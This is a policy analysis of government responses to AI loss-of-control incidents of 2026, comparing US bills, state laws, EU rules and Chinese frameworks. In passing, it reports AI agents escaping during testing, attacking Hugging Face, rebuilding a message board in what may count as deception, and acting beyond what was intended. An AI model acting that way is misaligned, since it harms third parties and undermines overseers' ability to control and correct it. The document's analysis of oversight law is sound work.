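The administration is less united than it sounds in its speeches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist. But Curi reports that he has also worked privately for some oversight, including voluntary Commerce Department reviews of models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used. The government has also used compulsory measures. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the start of July.

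### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress quickly proposed legislation after the July incidents. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a working way to shut them down. The British proposal would instead have given a minister the power to shut systems down. Another bipartisan plan, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents and identifying who built them. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

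*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. The September version would have required developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, and it would have replaced state laws on frontier models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The revised version would no longer replace stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would help with dangerous products, but the approval would come too late to stop an agent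 that escapes during testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, best fits the events of 2026. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where the incidents began, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a clear claim. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow about sixfold in that time.

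Until Congress acts, the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first in any state to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

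California's law is the most explicit American law on loss of control, but it may not have covered the best-known American case, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, and whether they committed deception by rebuilding a message board could be disputed.

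### The European Union and China

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

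The code of practice, which sets a low bar for loss of control, explains how to comply with the law. Developers may comply in other ways, but most of the leading ones signed the code or at least its safety chapter. Meta is the main exception. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the code mentions loss of control by name. It is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code therefore gives loss of control the same status as the main forms of misuse, which British and American federal law do not. It also sets short reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for grave disruption to critical infrastructure.

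The European rules also have a gap. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption probably covers the unreleased model behind most of the damage in July, although the Commission could have asked about the public model that took part. A fine or a withdrawal follows an investigation, so neither would stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

China's official warnings about AI are closer to a film plot than anything McCallum has said in public. The first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Both versions are advisory and come from a technical standards committee.

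China's binding rules mostly concern AI-generated content rather than loss of control. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must register them and undergo a security assessment. These assessments focus on what a chatbot says, including about politics. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, which gives them a kind of shutdown power, though they designed it more for censorship than for containment. The national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents.

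Other governments are preparing in smaller ways. Japan's AI Safety Institute has written an incident response framework that assumes "incidents are inevitable". It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. The UN Security Council also held a session on AI in September 2026, though such discussions don't oblige anyone to act.

### Money and powers compared

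| | Money | What the law requires of developers now | Power to stop a model | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | About $80 million a year for AISI | No duties specific to frontier AI | General emergency powers only | Inspections of developers; Manchester Compact |
| **US federal government** | About $10 million a year for AISI's counterpart | No general duty to prevent or report loss of control | No general power, but it has used export controls | 30-day access; accord; incident reports; three bills |
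| **US states** | No comparable figure | Safety frameworks and incident reports in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | Mainly fines | Independent audits in Illinois become compulsory in 2028 |
| **European Union** | No comparable figure | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models | Withdrawal from the European market | Signing the code of practice |
| **China** | No comparable figure | Registration and security assessment of many public services, mostly about content | Suspension of a service | *AI Safety Governance Framework* |

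The two budget figures come from Associated Press, which reports that the American centre receives about one-eighth as much as AISI. This slightly understates American spending, because the NSA and other agencies also study AI with their own money. Still, the country where most of the leading models are built spends very little on the one body whose main job is to test them. Britain's AISI is better funded, but it has no legal power to act if it finds that a model is dangerous.

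### Did the incidents change policy or only language?

Governments were already working on these risks before the incidents of July 2026. The White House had told NIST to plan for AI incidents in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented the problem on 14 May at a workshop with more than 400 participants. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from 4 June. On 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models, so he must have written most of it beforehand. The laws in California and Europe are older still.

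Some changes seem to follow from the incidents. The accord's promise about unintended access to other systems is hard to explain without them. On 9 October, the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure that same day by demanding immediate reports from developers, and within a week Michael was assigned to build a system to receive them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is also considering adding a second part to its main incident guide to cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. In Britain, the proposal to inspect developers came three months after AISI's own agents had acted in unintended ways. None of these measures was law by early December.

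Much of the new government work on AI still concerns misuse by people rather than loss of control. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, and the memorandum behind it stresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton, too, told CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing cyber threats. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he spent much of that interview on spies and rival countries.

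On the day of the accord, Trump ordered American officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. An official report of a "super intelligence control incident" may now describe an ordinary agent that filled in the wrong form. The new term will make such reports sound unnecessarily like a film.

Suppose OpenAI's agents broke out again in February 2027. If the company had kept its promises under the accord, it would have an internal team and an outside auditor, either of which might ask why nobody had switched on the monitoring software. Staff who found a message board in May would have an official name for what they had seen and three agencies they could tell, though they would not have to. California might be owed a report, depending on how its lawyers interpret the word "deceives", and New York would be owed one sooner if its own law applied.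 The European Commission could ask questions about any model already on sale. British officials would probably learn of it from the victim or the news, as they did in July, unless OpenAI chose to call them.
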